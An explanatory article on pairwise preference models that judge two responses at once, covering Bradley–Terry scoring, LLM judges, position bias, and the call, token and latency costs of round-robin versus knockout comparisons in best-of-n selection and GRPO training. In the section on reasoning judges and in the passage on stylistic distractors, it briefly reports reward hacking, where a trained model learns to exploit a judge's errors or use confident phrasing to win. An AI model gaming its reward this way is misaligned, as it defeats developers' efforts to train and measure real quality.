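# The inference cost of preference models that read two responses at once, in best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

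## What a joint-input preference model is and where it is used

A joint-input preference model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and two candidate responses and outputs which response is better, or the probability that one beats the other. Developers of large language models use these models in place of human raters, mostly for work that has no answer key, such as a travel plan or an essay. The common alternative is a pointwise scorer, which takes the prompt and one response and outputs a number. A pointwise scorer needs N runs to rank N responses, while comparing every pair takes N(N−1)/2 comparisons, or 120 for a group of 16. Much of the research on joint-input models is therefore about how to skip most of those comparisons without ending up with worse responses.

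### Scoring one response at a time

Pointwise scorers of the usual kind come out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of tuning a language model on people's choices between responses. The raw data are pairs: for some prompt, a person chose one response and rejected another. To get from choices to scores, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it assumes that every item i has a hidden strength p_i, and that a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e to the power of a score r_i turns this into

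P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it, and a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to another score.

To train the scorer, developers take a language model and add a small output layer that produces one number from the model's internal state at the end of the text. They run it on the chosen response and on the rejected one, and adjust it to reduce −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The training objective compares pairs, but the model reads each response separately, both in training and in use. The literature often calls this design a "preference model" too. Scoring responses this way assumes that one number per response captures everything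 relevant to any comparison, so it cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Reading two responses together

For a prompt x and responses y_i and y_j, a joint-input model computes f(x, y_i, y_j) instead of scoring each response separately as s_i = f(x, y_i). The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the joint design "pairwise" and the separate one "pointwise". It also distinguishes discriminative models, which output only a number, from generative models, which write text that contains the verdict. Joint-input models can be of either type.

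The trained classifier goes back to PairRanker, which Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) introduced in *LLM-BLENDER*. They had 11 open-source language models answer the same instructions and wanted to pick the best answer to each. Vicuna, the most frequent winner, ranked first on only 21% of the examples, so no single model would do as a default. PairRanker joins the prompt and two candidate answers into one sequence, separated by markers, and passes it through an encoder, a network whose attention layers can relate any word in one answer to any word in the other. It gives each candidate a score that is meaningful only within that pair, and the difference between the two scores is the model's confidence that the first is better. The training labels came from automatic metrics that measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text, so PairRanker learned to predict those metrics rather than human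 choices directly. Five pairs per prompt were enough for training. In use, PairRanker compared every pair by default, though Jiang and colleagues also gave a rule for picking a winner with fewer comparisons.

The other form is a general language model acting as judge. A developer puts the question, both responses and some criteria into a prompt and asks which response is better. The judge can answer immediately or write out its reasoning first, and reasoning seems to help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was trained as a pairwise judge in both styles. It agreed with the labels of a "gold-standard" judge 85.0% of the time with reasoning and 79.8% without. The two judges also had very different effects as sources of reward. A model trained against the reasoning judge was rated highly by the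 gold-standard judge, while one trained against the non-reasoning judge learned to exploit that judge's errors, a failure known as reward hacking. The drawback is that a reasoning judge has to generate its reasoning on every call, while a PairRanker call takes one pass through an encoder.

### Picking a winner and grading a group

Joint-input models have two main uses, and they ask for different things.

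In best-of-n selection, a system samples several responses to one prompt and returns the one that the preference model ranks first. The order of the remaining responses, such as the bottom ten of sixteen, doesn't affect what the user receives.

Reinforcement learning is more demanding. The algorithm that matters most here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to one prompt, gives each a reward, and makes the model more likely to produce the ones that beat the group's average. The quantity that drives the update is the advantage:

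A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the rewards in the group. To train its reasoning model, the company DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which makes 512 responses that each need a reward. Most of DeepSeek's rewards came from rules, such as checking a final answer in mathematics. Where no rule exists, a preference model has to supply them, and it has to grade the whole group, since the worst response affects the update as much as the best. A joint-input model has no r_i to put into the formula, so its users have to build one out of comparisons, typically the share that each response wins.

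GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains much of the interest in joint input. It gives a group of near-identical scores the same spread of advantages as a group with real differences. For four responses, rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do rewards of 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert also points out that questions the model answers correctly nearly always or almost never produce larger advantages, because their rewards have a small standard deviation.

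That is harmless if the small gaps are real, but it does considerable damage if they are not. In the second group, scoring errors of 0.03 on two responses could raise the weakest from 0.82 to 0.85 and lower the best from 0.88 to 0.85. The best response's advantage would then be zero, and the runner-up's would rise from 0.45 to 1.41 even though its own score had not changed.

### Why anyone pays for joint input

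The first reason is that small differences are easier to see side by side. Jiang and colleagues argued that answers from competent models are often close in quality, and that short answers may differ by a few words but greatly in helpfulness or harm. A model that scores one answer at a time has to detect those words without a second answer for comparison and weight them correctly on an absolute scale. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) argues that when two responses to a query differ only in whether they meet a criterion, comparing them isolates that criterion. Weak judges seem to benefit most from comparison. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) found that small open models were close to random guessing when judging reasoning traces one at a time, but much steadier when comparing them.

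The second reason is noise. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan trips and write research reports, and found that pointwise scores within a group bunched together, typically between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. For one example query, the scores of different responses in a single round of judging varied about as much as the score of one response did when the judge scored it repeatedly. Since a single round already includes the judge's noise, little of that spread can reflect real differences between responses. GRPO then divides by the spread, which magnifies the noise along with any real difference. This is only one query, but the training results are consistent with it. GRPO with pointwise scores left the agent's average win rate on travel planning at its starting value of 16.4%, while a version that ranked each group through a tournament of comparisons reached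 41.8%. Joint input may not explain the whole gain, because the comparing judge also read the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the pointwise judge read only the final answers.

### Where pointwise judging does better

The advantage is not universal. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and recorded which response each of four open judge models preferred. They then had another model, told to keep the content unchanged, rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, more learned and wordy, or more flattering. The judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when they compared the two responses together, but in only 9% when they scored each one separately.

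A second experiment used pairs designed to be equal: both responses followed every formatting instruction and differed only in style. The judges gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them, even though the options explicitly included a tie.

These findings and ArenaRL's probably reflect the same property. Reading responses side by side magnifies any difference between them, and the judge cannot reliably distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't. A scorer that gives nearly every response the same score is hard to distract, but for the same reason it is little use for telling good responses from slightly better ones. Distraction is still a real concern for reinforcement learning, because a model in training will learn to use confident phrasing to win comparisons. Tripathi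 and colleagues tested three distractors on judges of 3 to 72 billion parameters and left judges that reason before the verdict to later work, so it is unclear how far the 35% applies to the strongest current judges.

Comparisons are also noisy. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of deliberately close responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair, although the same judges' separate scores for the two responses were less than half a point apart out of ten.

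Joint input is not always more accurate than pointwise scoring. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) converted pointwise scores into pairwise verdicts and found no significant difference overall in how well the two methods matched the reference labels. Many of the judges gave every item the same pointwise score, which made the scores useless for ranking. When the scores did vary, they sometimes matched the labels better than direct comparison did. On one measure of coherence, Qwen 2.5 72B's chance-corrected agreement was 0.353 with pointwise scores and 0.245 with direct comparison. A developer would do well to check whether a pointwise scorer gives varied scores on the task at hand before paying for a more expensive method.

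### Order bias

A joint-input model's verdict can also depend on which response comes first, a defect that a pointwise scorer cannot have because it reads one response at a time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured this effect in 21 language-model judges. They showed each judge every pair in both orders and calculated how far the share of verdicts for whichever response came first was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. In the 16 judges they tested for consistency, swapping the responses changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark with objectively correct answers. Norman et al. turned off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so judges that reason first may behave differently.

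Running the judge again in the same order does not help with position bias. Qwen 3 8B, the most biased of the 21 judges, was also among the most repeatable, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992. Low bias on one task is also weak evidence of low bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a modest bias of 4.1 points in the tests by Norman and colleagues, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that the same model gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs from SummEval, a benchmark of machine-written summaries. In 794 of those pairs, it chose the second summary in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave order-dependent verdicts on 142 pairs and favored the second position much less strongly.

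The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders. Let d be the margin by which the judge favours response y_i on its merits, and b the bonus it gives to whichever response comes first. The margin for y_i is then d + b when it comes first and d − b when it comes second. These sum to 2d, so the bias cancels if the bonus is the same in both orders. ArenaRL (Zhang et al.) uses this method, summing the scores that the judge gives both responses in each order. PairRanker, which is trained on pairs in shuffled order, also runs on both orders.

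A judge that outputs only a verdict gives the sign of the margin but not its size. If b is larger than d, the two verdicts contradict each other and the sum cannot be computed. The usual advice, as in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to accept a verdict that survives the swap and to record a tie otherwise. This removes a false preference but does not recover the true one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that order bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality, so these ties are most common where a true preference would be most useful. When DeepSeek used a language model to label training pairs for its helpfulness reward model, it queried the judge four times per pair with the order chosen at random, averaged the results, and discarded the pairs whose scores were too close. That works for building a dataset,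 where a developer can discard pairs. In best-of-n selection or GRPO the close pairs have to stay, and trying both orders doubles the number of judge calls.

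## Counting the cost: calls, tokens and waiting time

A round-robin compares every pair among N responses, which takes judge calls, tokens and waiting time. Reducing one of these does not necessarily reduce the others. For instance, a knockout tournament needs far fewer calls than a round-robin but can still take longer to finish.

### Calls

A round-robin takes N(N−1)/2 comparisons, because each of the N responses is compared with the N−1 others and each comparison involves two responses. Judging every pair in both orders doubles this to N(N−1) calls. A knockout drops the loser of each comparison, so it takes N−1 comparisons to leave one response.

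| N | Pointwise calls | Round-robin, one order | Round-robin, both orders | Knockout, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 14 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 | 30 |
| 64 | 64 | 2,016 | 4,032 | 126 |

A weak judge's verdict often depends on which response comes first, so skipping the second order is risky. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed open models pairs of edited images in both orders. Qwen3.5-9B's two verdicts conflicted on 54.7% of the pairs, and those of the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B on 25.5%. In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) halved the number of calls by judging each pair once, in a random order. This turns the bias into noise, some of which averages out over a response's N−1 opponents.

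One step of reinforcement learning in *Range-GRPO* (2026) uses 64 prompts with 8 responses to each. A pointwise scorer needs 512 calls. A round-robin within each group needs 64 × 28 = 1,792 comparisons, or 3,584 calls in both orders. The size of the groups matters more than the total number of responses. DeepSeek's steps also had 512 responses, but in groups of 16, so a round-robin within each group would take 3,840 comparisons.

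### Tokens

Calls are not all the same size. Suppose that the prompt is p tokens long and each response s tokens. A pointwise call reads p + s tokens and a comparison reads p + 2s, so the totals for one group, in one order, are:

- pointwise scoring: N(p + s)
- round-robin: N(N−1)/2 × (p + 2s)

When responses are much longer than the prompt, a round-robin reads about N−1 times as many tokens as pointwise scoring, because the judge reads each response once for every opponent. With a prompt of 200 tokens and eight responses of 2,000 tokens each, pointwise scoring reads 17,600 tokens and a round-robin reads 117,600, or 6.7 times as many. Over the 64 prompts of the example, the totals are 1.1 million and 7.5 million tokens.

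In a knockout, the number of calls grows only linearly with the number of responses, but it still reads more tokens than pointwise scoring. With both orders it reads 2(N−1)(p + 2s) tokens, compared with N(p + s) for pointwise scoring. For long responses the ratio is about 4(N−1)/N, which is 3.5 for eight responses and approaches 4 as N grows. One factor of two comes from reading two responses per call and the other from judging both orders. Guan and Du (2026), who ran knockouts of this kind in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, also put the input cost at up to about four times that of checking each solution separately. The ratio is smaller when the prompt is long and the responses are short, as in summarizing a document, and falls towards 2(N−1)/N, or 1.75 for eight responses.

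These counts include only the tokens the judge reads, but a reasoning judge also writes. Writing takes longer per token because the model reads its input in parallel but generates its output one token at a time. *OPPO* (2025) reports processor utilization below 40% while generating responses. If the judge writes r tokens per call, a round-robin adds N(N−1)/2 × r output tokens, while a pointwise judge that reasons at the same length adds N × r.

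How large r can get depends on the developer's limit on the judge's output. In *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed their judge up to 20,000 tokens per call and the model in training up to 15,000 per response. Under those limits, a round-robin over eight responses could generate 560,000 tokens of judging for 120,000 tokens of responses. Zhou and colleagues told their judge to keep its analysis under 500 words, which is perhaps 700 tokens, or about 20,000 for all 28 comparisons. Moving from the first limit to the second saves far more tokens than replacing the round-robin with a knockout would, though a judge that reasons less may also judge worse.

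### Waiting time

The comparisons in a round-robin don't depend on each other's results, so with enough hardware they can all run at once, and the wait is only as long as the slowest call. A knockout has to finish each round before it can pair up the winners, so its log₂ N rounds must run one after another. That means three rounds for 8 responses, four for 16 and six for 64. Guan and Du name this as a drawback of their method, since checking solutions separately takes a single parallel batch.

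Which method finishes first therefore depends on how many calls the judge's servers can handle together. Suppose that every call takes 10 seconds, and take the step with 64 groups of eight again, judging each pair in one order:

| Method | 256 calls at a time | 2,048 calls at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring (512 calls) | 20 s | 10 s |
| Knockout (448 calls in three rounds) | 30 s | 30 s |
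| Round-robin (1,792 calls) | 70 s | 10 s |

The round-robin is slower than both pointwise scoring and the knockout on the small cluster. On the large cluster, the round-robin is as fast as pointwise scoring, and the knockout takes three times as long as either.

Zhou and colleagues' training runs, which had enough judge capacity to avoid congestion, resemble the right-hand column. One run judged every group by round-robin, at 28 calls per group. Another used a pointwise judge on only the 47% of groups where an answer checker gave every response the same reward, which averaged 3.8 calls per group across all groups. The average step times were nearly identical, at 10.5 and 10.6. The extra calls still cost money, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs additional processors or paid access to a judge. Where judging is the bottleneck, making fewer calls directly shortens training.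 In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), reducing the calls per prompt from 28 to 21 cut training time from 88.59 to 67.77 hours.

### Why the cost weighs more in reinforcement learning

In best-of-n selection, a system judges one set of responses per prompt. In reinforcement learning, it must judge responses at every step, and it cannot reuse earlier verdicts because the model produces new responses each time. Zhou and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps with 480 responses per step in groups of eight. A round-robin within every group would take 1,680 comparisons per step and about 2.5 million over the run.

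Developers can hide some of this by judging finished responses while the model generates more. Bai and colleagues give the arithmetic for K batches, each taking t_g seconds to generate and t_r seconds to judge. Doing the two in turn takes K(t_g + t_r). Overlapping them on separate hardware takes

t_g + t_r + (K − 1) × max(t_g, t_r).

If each of eight batches takes 10 seconds to generate and 8 seconds to judge pointwise, judging one batch while generating the next cuts the total from 144 seconds to 88, only 8 more than generation alone. If a round-robin makes judging 3.5 times as long, at 28 seconds per batch, the total is 234 seconds even with overlap, because judging is now the longer stage and overlap saves time only on the shorter one.

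Real systems gain less than the ideal but still a good deal, although the number of judge calls stays the same. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), an added scoring stage lengthened a training step for a 7-billion-parameter model from 156 to 289 seconds when it ran separately, but only to 196 seconds when it ran alongside generation. Zhao and colleagues moved processors between generating, judging and training as the load shifted. Their system processed 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens per second as the same 128 processors with fixed roles.

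Slow judging can also make the training data stale. In asynchronous training, generation continues while the model is being updated, so a response may come from a version several steps old by the time it is used in an update. Zhou and colleagues point out that a round-robin makes this worse for a given amount of judging hardware. The responses in a group finish at different times, and when the longest one finishes, a round-robin still has N−1 calls to make, compared with one for a pointwise scorer. *OPPO* reports that training with data five steps old slowed learning and lowered the quality of the final model.

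Each of these calls takes far more input tokens when the responses include long traces, the records of everything a model wrote on the way to its answer. Zhou and colleagues note that a pair of complete reasoning traces can easily exceed 160,000 input tokens. At that length, a round-robin over eight traces requires about 4.5 million input tokens per prompt, and the step with 64 prompts would require 287 million. Their judge could take only 32,768 tokens, so they gave it the shorter reasoning that the model includes in its response. An agent that makes tens or hundreds of tool calls per task may well produce a trace just as long.

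### The judge's share of training time

Published measurements of judging time per training step vary widely. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), where a judge checked medical answers against lists of criteria, the median step took 2,274 seconds, of which judging took 1,451 (about 64%) and generation 460. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), which also graded against criteria, computing rewards took 60 seconds of a 115-second step. Changing the grader cut this to 18 seconds, with only a slight loss in the trained model's score.

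In other systems, the judge adds little to training time. *RollPacker* (2025) measured the training of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code and a task scored by a 7-billion-parameter judge. Computing rewards took 5% to 13% of the time for each step, while generating responses of up to 16,000 tokens took about 70%. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), replacing a random reward with one from a generative model lengthened a two-minute step by 6%.

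These figures give a rough idea of how much time a round-robin would add. A round-robin over groups of eight makes 3.5 times as many calls as judging each response once. If judging each response once takes a fraction f of a step, and judging time grows in proportion to the number of calls, the step becomes 1 + 2.5f times as long. That adds about an eighth to the step when f is 5%, and about a third when f is 13%. When f is 64%, the step would take 2.6 times as long. Spare judging capacity would lower these estimates, and the longer input of each comparison would raise them.

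Fewer measurements exist for rewards built from comparisons or rankings. *RRC* (2026), which turns a judge's rankings into rewards, ran its judges in parallel and overlapped them with training. One version raised training time from 10.5 to 13.2 hours, and another raised it only to 10.6. A ranking-based reward can therefore add little training time if the developer controls the number of calls and the schedule.

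### When the quadratic term does not matter

A round-robin needs no more calls than pointwise scoring for groups of two or three responses. Two responses need one comparison or two pointwise calls, and three responses need three of either. Some developers use a round-robin for groups of eight, even though it needs more calls than pointwise scoring at that size. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained an image generator on groups of eight images, using each image's win rate against the other seven as its reward. A round-robin is much harder to justify for best-of-64 selection, where it needs 2,016 comparisons.

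The number of comparisons also matters less with a small classifier, because it generates no text. PairRanker needs 110 encoder passes to compare 11 answers in both orders, while the models that produced the answers had to generate them token by token. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports times for judges with and without written output, although they scored responses separately rather than in pairs. Over a training run, a probe (a small classifier attached to a language model's internal state) used 8,046 seconds of judge time, while a judge that wrote out its assessments used 84,662 seconds. The judge that wrote was also 4.7 times larger, so writing explains only part of the difference.

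The remaining case is generation that costs far more than judging. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that generation took 84% to 91% of training time with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% at 32,000 or more. For a judge that reasons, a quick test is to compare the tokens it writes in a round-robin with the tokens in the responses:

[N(N−1)/2 × r] / (N × s) = (N−1)r / (2s).

With eight responses of 10,000 tokens each and verdicts of 200, the judge writes 7% as many tokens as the model in training. With responses and verdicts of 1,000 tokens each, it writes 3.5 times as many. These ratios understate the judge's inference cost if the judge is larger than the model in training, as when Zhou and colleagues used a judge of 685 billion parameters to train a model of 8 billion. They also leave out the tokens the judge reads. In the first example, the judge writes only 5,600 tokens per group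 of eight responses but reads at least 560,000.

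## What a full round-robin computes, and what it means to lose accuracy

A round-robin produces a table with one entry for each pair of responses. To pick a winner or set rewards, a developer has to turn the table into one number per response, and two sensible ways of doing so can pick different winners from the same comparisons. The accuracy lost by switching to a less compute-intensive method therefore depends on what the round-robin was meant to calculate and how reliable its result was.

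### Mean win rates and head-to-head wins

Let q_ij be the probability that the judge prefers response i to response j. The usual summary is the mean win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda score. Yan, Craswell and colleagues (2022), in *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits*, write it as

b_i = (sum of q_ij over all j ≠ i) / (N − 1),

which is the chance that response i beats an opponent picked at random from the rest of the group. The Copeland score ignores margins and counts the opponents that a response beats more often than not. A response that beats every opponent is the Condorcet winner. Some groups have no Condorcet winner, but where one exists it also has the highest Copeland score.

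Authors use these names inconsistently. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) defines a "Copeland winner" as the option with the largest sum of margins. When the margins are graded, that option is the Borda winner.

### Four responses, two winners

Suppose a judge has the following preferences among four responses. Each entry is the probability that the response in the row beats the one in the column.

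| | A | B | C | D | Mean win rate | Opponents beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.550 | 3 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.717 | 2 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.20 | – | 0.60 | 0.417 | 1 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 | – | 0.317 | 0 |

B has the highest mean win rate because it beats C and D heavily. A has the highest Copeland score and is the Condorcet winner because it beats every other response, though narrowly. There is a good case for choosing A in best-of-n selection, since the judge would pick it over any alternative. The case for B is that A's 55% win rates are close to 50%, so a small error by the judge could reverse all three of A's wins.

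These preferences contain no cycle, because every comparison agrees with the order A, B, C, D. But no Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce them. A beats B, C and D with the same probability, so those three would need equal scores, and B would then beat C 50% of the time instead of 80%. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, give the general test that scores fit only if the margins around every set of three items sum to zero. In the Bradley–Terry model the margin is the log-odds, which is 0.20 for A over B, 1.39 for B over C and −0.20 for C over A, for a total of 1.39. Singh and Davidov call the part that no scores can explain a cyclic component, and point out that preferences can have one without forming an actual cycle.

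A developer can still find the closest-fitting Bradley–Terry scores by maximum likelihood. On a complete round-robin, these scores reproduce each response's mean win rate exactly, so they rank the responses in Borda order. Here they imply that B has a 63% chance of beating A, although the judge's estimate was 45%.

The form of the judge's output can also determine which response wins without the developer noticing. If the judge is a classifier that outputs probabilities, the natural score is the mean win rate, which selects B. If the judge always returns the more likely verdict, A wins all three of its comparisons. If it instead samples each verdict with the probabilities in the table, a response's share of wins equals its mean win rate on average, but a single round-robin estimates that rate poorly. B would win all three of its comparisons in 32% of round-robins and A in 17%, while two or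 three responses would tie for first in 44%.

Judging each pair in both orders can produce ties. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (Qin, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) gives a search result one point for each opponent it beats in both orders and half a point when the two verdicts conflict. If order bias turned A's three narrow wins into ties, A would score 1.5 points and B 2.5.

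The mean win rate and the Copeland score give the same order if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which Yan and colleagues assume for human judgments. Under this condition, if i beats j and j beats k, then i beats k by at least the larger of those two margins. In the example, A would have to beat C at least 80% of the time. Real preferences often violate this condition. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) reports that the Borda winner (the option with the highest mean win rate) and the Copeland winner coincided in only 51% of the preference matrices tested, which came from comparisons of search-ranking methods.

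### When the preferences form a cycle

If C instead beats A with probability 0.55 and nothing else changes, the preferences form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each of the three beats two opponents, so they tie on Copeland score and there is no Condorcet winner. B is still well ahead on mean win rate, with 0.717 against 0.517 for A, 0.450 for C and 0.317 for D.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that choosing the highest Borda score represents a group of people badly in such cases, because any single choice hides their disagreement. One alternative is to choose at random, with probabilities set so that the choice has at least an even chance against every opponent. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) define this as the von Neumann winner in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* and show that one always exists. In the cyclic example, each response's probability is proportional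 to the margin between the other two, so this rule returns A 75% of the time and B and C 12.5% each, even though B has by far the highest mean win rate. The argument for randomizing is weaker with a single automated judge, whose cycles may simply be mistakes.

In practice these rules seem to differ less than the example suggests. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, sampled 64 responses per prompt and filled in the whole table with a preference model of 8 billion parameters. They then selected a response either by mean win rate or by the von Neumann rule, which they call Best-of-Nash. A separate judge compared the selected responses with reference answers, giving these win rates, with draws counted as half:

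| Dataset | Unselected response | Highest mean win rate | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

Each dataset supplied 100 prompts, so gaps of one to three points could be chance. The results are close partly because both rules often return the same response. They do so whenever the response with the highest mean win rate is also the Condorcet winner, which was true in 73.8% of the groups that Hosseini and colleagues checked.

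The same paper compares a full table with pointwise scoring. Hosseini and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter model in two ways on the same pairs, as a Bradley–Terry pointwise scorer and as a joint-input model. When choosing among 128 responses, the pointwise scorer raised the win rate from 47% to 64%, and Best-of-Nash with the joint-input model raised it to 68%. The additional four points required 8,128 comparisons per prompt instead of 128 pointwise calls.

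### The mean win rate as a training target

In reinforcement learning, the mean win rate estimates something more general than success within one group. Let π be the current policy, meaning the model as it stands at this step of training. The win rate of a response y against the current policy is

P(y ≻ π | x) = the average of P(y ≻ y′ | x) over responses y′ sampled from π.

The other responses in a GRPO group are sampled from the policy, so a response's mean win rate against them estimates its win rate against the policy. Swamy and colleagues used this quantity as a reward in simulated control tasks. Wu, Sun and colleagues applied it to language models in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024). Their method raises the probability of responses that win more than half of their comparisons and lowers that of the rest. A win rate against a stated policy is well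 defined without the Bradley–Terry model, as *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) notes.

The estimate is rough, however. With win-or-lose verdicts, the estimated win rate of a response whose true rate is 50% has a standard error of √(0.25/7) = 0.19 in a group of eight, and 0.13 in a group of sixteen. Even a full round-robin can't reliably order two middling responses at these sizes, and skipping comparisons increases the error. The rewards also don't reflect the group's overall quality. Every comparison is worth one point in total, so the average win rate in a round-robin is always 50%, whether the responses are all excellent or all poor.

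The choice of score strongly affects the update. In the original example, without the cycle, GRPO turns the mean win rates into advantages of 0.33 for A, 1.44 for B, −0.56 for C and −1.22 for D. If the reward is instead the Copeland score, the share of opponents beaten, the advantages are 1.34 for A, 0.45 for B, −0.45 for C and −1.34 for D. B's advantage is more than four times A's with mean win rates, but A's is three times B's with Copeland scores.

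B's advantage under mean win rates doesn't last, because a response's mean win rate depends on which other responses the policy produces. As training makes C and D rarer, B loses the easy wins that raised its average. Once C and D each make up less than about 7% of the model's responses, A has a higher win rate than B. Swamy and colleagues prove that an idealized version of this process, averaged over training, approaches the von Neumann winner, which in this example is A. A real training run might not reach A, since early updates towards B could make A too rare to appear in a group of eight responses.

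The comparisons are hard to avoid because the opponents need to come from the current policy. In their control tasks, Swamy and colleagues kept a queue of 10 to 100 recent attempts and scored each new attempt against them. They note that this works only when every attempt is at the same task. With a language model, each prompt needs its own opponents, so the developer has to sample and compare several responses to every prompt.

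### Three measures of lost accuracy

Papers on methods that use less compute than a full round-robin measure lost accuracy in different ways, and a method can do well on one measure and badly on another. Agreement with the round-robin is the easiest to measure because it needs no labels. A developer checks how often the method picks the same winner, or how closely its ranking matches. Measuring correctness requires ground truth, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. Measuring the quality of the trained model requires a separate training run for each method and an independent evaluation of the results.

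How often a shortcut agrees with the full round-robin only loosely limits how accurate the shortcut can be. If the round-robin picks a correct answer for 70% of prompts and the shortcut picks the same response on 80% of prompts, the shortcut's accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, because on the other 20% it may have replaced correct answers with wrong ones or wrong answers with correct ones. If most of the sampled responses are correct, many disagreements only replace one correct answer with another, which doesn't change accuracy.

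In Qin and colleagues' experiments, methods that made fewer comparisons than a round-robin sometimes scored higher than it and sometimes lower. The experiments reordered 100 passages for each search query and scored the top passage against human relevance labels, on a scale of 0 to 100. A round-robin took 4,950 comparisons. The method that used the fewest, a sliding window, took under 1,000. It started from a keyword search's ranking and made ten passes from the bottom of the list to the top, swapping neighbors whenever the model preferred the lower one.

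| Model and test set | Round-robin | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 (20B), 2019 | 73.6 | 78.3 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B), 2020 | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| Flan-T5-XXL (11B), 2019 | 72.1 | 64.7 |
| Flan-T5-XXL (11B), 2020 | 82.4 | 75.0 |

The test sets have only 43 and 54 queries, so some of these differences may be noise. The sliding window also benefits from the keyword ranking, which the round-robin uses only to break ties. A shortcut that uses such outside information can be more correct than the round-robin because their results sometimes differ.

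Agreement with the round-robin is an even weaker guide to how good the trained model will be. ArenaRL trained the same model separately with rewards from a round-robin and from a seeded knockout, using groups of eight responses. The resulting models had average win rates of 32.9% and 32.5% on travel planning. Zhang and colleagues describe the knockout as nearly as accurate in estimating advantages, but these figures measure the quality of the trained models, not the accuracy of the advantage estimates. Two methods could rank the same groups quite differently and still produce equally good models if their errors varied from group to group and averaged out over many updates. A method that nearly always agrees with the round-robin could also do harm if its few errors consistently favored one style of response, since the model would learn to write in that style.

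Agreement on the winner is also too weak a test for reinforcement learning, which needs a grade for every response in the group. A method could find the best of eight responses every time and still rank the other seven at random.

### Is the round-robin a gold standard?

Zhang and colleagues call the round-robin the "gold standard" for judging tournaments that use fewer comparisons, and label its result an upper bound. This is partly justified, because every response meets the same opponents, so none gets easier opponents by chance, and random errors partly average out. Yet in their comparison, the model trained with the knockout had higher win rates than the one trained with the round-robin on two of the five travel subtasks, with 69.9% against 66.3% on finding nearby places and 34.9% against 32.1% on one-day trips. Each subtask had 50 test queries, so these gaps could be due to chance,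 but the round-robin also has faults that more comparisons cannot fix.

The most serious limitation of a full round-robin is that it repeats the judge's systematic errors. Suppose that D has the assertive style that judges often favored in the experiments by Tripathi and colleagues, and that this style adds 0.25 to its chance of winning each comparison. D's mean win rate rises from 0.317 to 0.567, moving it from last place to second, ahead of A at 0.467. Running every comparison again would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may inherit the preference model's biases, particularly on prompts unlike its training data.

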